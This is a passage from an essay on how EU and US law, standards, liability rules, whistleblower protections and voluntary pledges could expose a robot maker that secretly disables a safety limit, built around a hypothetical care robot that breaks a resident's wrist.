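Several other European Union requirements would help an investigator looking for a hidden rule. Makers must let users test a machine's safety functions, where applicable, and supply any special equipment needed for the tests. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, and keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years. If it is designed to learn and act with some autonomy, it must also keep data about its safety decisions for a year. This record is close to the ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed.

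National authorities can demand these records, and the source code if they need it to check compliance. They can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, like the factory arm with its sheet of steel.

The regulation doesn't apply to most cars and trains, which have their own safety laws, or to machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so it wouldn't cover Uber's test car, Newag's trains or RoboCop. It also excludes many household appliances. Somebody will therefore have to decide whether a humanoid that washes the dishes is an appliance, which is the same kind of question that Hart's toy car raised.

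### The AI Act's later dates

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many that people's safety depends on. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

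Some robot systems could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the example of a vision system that detects people. The Omnibus removed the overlap by taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as "relocated" rather than dropped, which is fair if the Commission finishes on time. But a robot arm sold in the eighteen months or so before that deadline will have to meet only the general rules for machines.

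A robot that counts as a medical device stays directly under the AI Act. But if its maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, the maker can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A maker with a weak design therefore has a reason to sell one robot early and then avoid significant changes, even those that would make the robot safer.

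Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. This could matter for a robot that takes its rules in plain language, since the audits would cover the company that trained its language model. They wouldn't cover the robot maker that wrote the instructions or set the score at which the robot stops.

### A standard for arms, and one for legs

Standards supply the numbers that laws leave out. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the force limits for robots that work beside people, which were previously in a separate document. The standard is voluntary, and no inspector enforces it. But when the European Union officially recognises a standard, authorities presume that a machine that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so makers have a strong reason to comply.

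The standard suits factory arms better than humanoids. Cutting the power makes an arm bolted to the floor safer, but it makes a humanoid fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency stop. An ISO committee has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. Until it is finished, humanoid makers have to work out for themselves what an emergency stop should do.

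### A care robot without its force limit

Suppose a company sells care homes a robot that helps residents out of bed. According to its specification, its hands never squeeze with more than 140 newtons. Heavier residents slip, so the robot keeps abandoning lifts and the homes complain. The company sends out a software update that turns off the limit when the robot lifts someone over 80 kilograms. The company tells no one about the change. Some months later, the robot breaks the wrist of a woman who weighs 90 kilograms.

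Hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered the hidden rule before she was hurt. No outside body was required to examine the limit, because it was a fixed number in ordinary code. The care home could test the robot's grip, but a nurse who put her own hand in it, or used it to lift a 60-kilogram dummy, would find the limit working. Staff could see that the robot had a new software version, but not what had changed. A technical audit might have found the trigger, but nobody had ordered one. The national authority could demand the code and the log, but it is obliged to investigate only when it has "sufficient reason to believe" that a machine presents a risk, which in practice often means after an injury or a tip.

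After the injury, the woman can sue the company under the Product Liability Directive. The new version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and lawyers had disputed whether the 1985 version did. If the company is outside the European Union, she can also sue the importer. Because the company controlled the update, it can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

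Under strict product liability, a person suing over a robot injury has to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, let alone dishonest.

Proving a defect is still hard for someone who can't read the code, so the directive lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has made a plausible case. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the company refuses, or if the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

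She may have trouble getting the robot's log. The Machinery Regulation requires the company to keep it "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to a national authority, so the company's lawyers may argue that she can't have it. It isn't clear whether a court would agree.

If the care home itself had switched off the limit, she would probably have a claim against the home instead, and would usually have to show that it was negligent. The record of software changes would then protect the maker.

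### Why compensation isn't enough

The woman receives the same compensation whether the company made a mistake or concealed a rule. If switching off the limit saves the company €5 million in sales, and the robot injures three people who each receive €200,000, the company is still €4.4 million ahead.

A penalty has to make up the difference, and it has to allow for the chance that nobody finds out. Let *G* be what the company gains from the hidden rule, *p* the chance that it gets caught, and *F* the total it then pays. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if:

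*pF* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G*/*p*

If the company expects to be caught one time in four, the fine *F* has to exceed €20 million. Better inspection works as well as a bigger fine, since doubling the probability of being caught, *p*, halves the fine required.

The European Union lets its member states set the penalties for breaking the Machinery Regulation. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and may be criminal for serious infringements. A fine that would ruin a small robot maker might not deter a large one. Prison works differently because a company can't serve an employee's sentence for him. One of Volkswagen's engineers, for example, was sentenced to prison.

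### Protecting the people who know

The company's own engineers knew about the care robot's trigger from the start. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers product safety. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a way to report breaches internally, and workers may also go straight to an authority. If a company dismisses someone after a report, it must prove it had another reason.

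This rule about proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. California, where Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI, has a similar rule. Once an employee shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A dispute over whether Gruendel performed badly is the kind such a rule can decide.

These whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a broken rule. An engineer who regrets disabling a legally required limit has a definite violation to report, but one who only thinks a humanoid is too strong may not, because the standard it ought to meet doesn't exist yet.

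A whistleblower can win in court and still never work in the industry again, so protection from dismissal doesn't make reporting attractive. American vehicle safety law pays informants between 10% and 30% of large penalties. In 2021, a former Hyundai engineer received more than $24 million under this scheme, which doesn't cover robots.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Companies also make safety promises voluntarily. Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning behind such a condition is that a company that pauses alone falls behind while others continue, so the public gains little from the pause.

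That reasoning has some merit, and it would also apply to a robot maker that fitted an expensive force limit when its rivals did not. But it supports a rule that binds every competitor, and it shows why one company's promise is weak protection. The company can withdraw the promise just when keeping it becomes expensive, and nobody outside has a right to object. At least Anthropic changed its policy in public, so people who had relied on the pledge could find out.

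In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor appointed under it might still find problems, and a signatory that refused an auditor would be embarrassed but would face no penalty under the accord.

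A voluntary promise can gain legal force when a company uses it to sell something. If the maker of the care robot disables the 140-newton limit and then advertises it anyway, the company has probably broken the law on misleading advertising, even in a country with no law on robots.

### The cost of checking

Robot makers object that rules delay useful machines. If a care robot arrives a year late, more nurses injure their backs lifting people in the meantime. The European Union conceded part of this objection in 2026, acknowledging that late standards had made the AI Act a heavier burden than expected.

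The objection is a good one against duties that nobody yet knows how to meet, but much weaker against a force limit, which makers have known how to build for years. The Machinery Regulation also keeps the delay small, because the outside body examines only the learning safety system and the maker assesses the rest of the robot. Makers who want to improve a learned detector every week have a stronger complaint, because each new version may need another examination. A fixed limit in ordinary code that the weekly updates can't change would let them update the detector with less risk.

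### What certifiers get to see

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that certifiers depend on documents from the makers who pay them. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and staff hid the evidence before they arrived. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although it had to act on evidence that they might not meet the requirements.

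Later European rules on medical devices require surprise visits at least once every five years. Authorities that police products in general have a more useful power, which is to buy a product under a false identity, test it and reverse-engineer its software. An inspector who did this with the care robot would at least be examining the version that customers receive, without relying on the maker's account of it. How often authorities do this depends on their budgets, and few inspectors have Dragon Sector's skills.

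Compliance documents have some value even when they are false, because somebody has to sign the declaration that the robot complies. That signature can be evidence against a particular person where before there was only a vague suspicion about the company, and an engineer who refuses to sign may become a witness.

### When the government is the builder

All these laws depend on the state wanting the safety rule. The Machinery Regulation excludes police and military machines, and the British principles make an exception for national security. A government that wants its police robots to ignore crimes by ministers also employs the people who would have to investigate.

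Governments have concealed weaknesses in machines before. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. They had it weaken many of the machines so that they could read the messages. In 1977, after the Americans complained that they could no longer read messages from Syria, the company dismissed an engineer who had been fixing the weakness for a customer. Journalists exposed the operation in 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about it since 1993.

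Crypto AG's customers could have protected themselves by having their own experts examine the machines, and a few seem to have been suspicious. A government that imports robots can do the same. Within a country, the best hope is for other parts of the state to check the part that builds the robots. A court can demand a police robot's records when it tries someone whom the robot arrested, and a parliament can refuse to pay for machines that its own auditors haven't inspected. None of this helps much where the government controls the courts and the parliament, or where the machine is secret. Whistleblower laws are also weakest on national security.

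The city in *RoboCop* is in a better position than most victims of a dishonest state, because it hires OCP under a contract. The city could have insisted that its own engineers read every directive, including the classified one, before the robot went on patrol.
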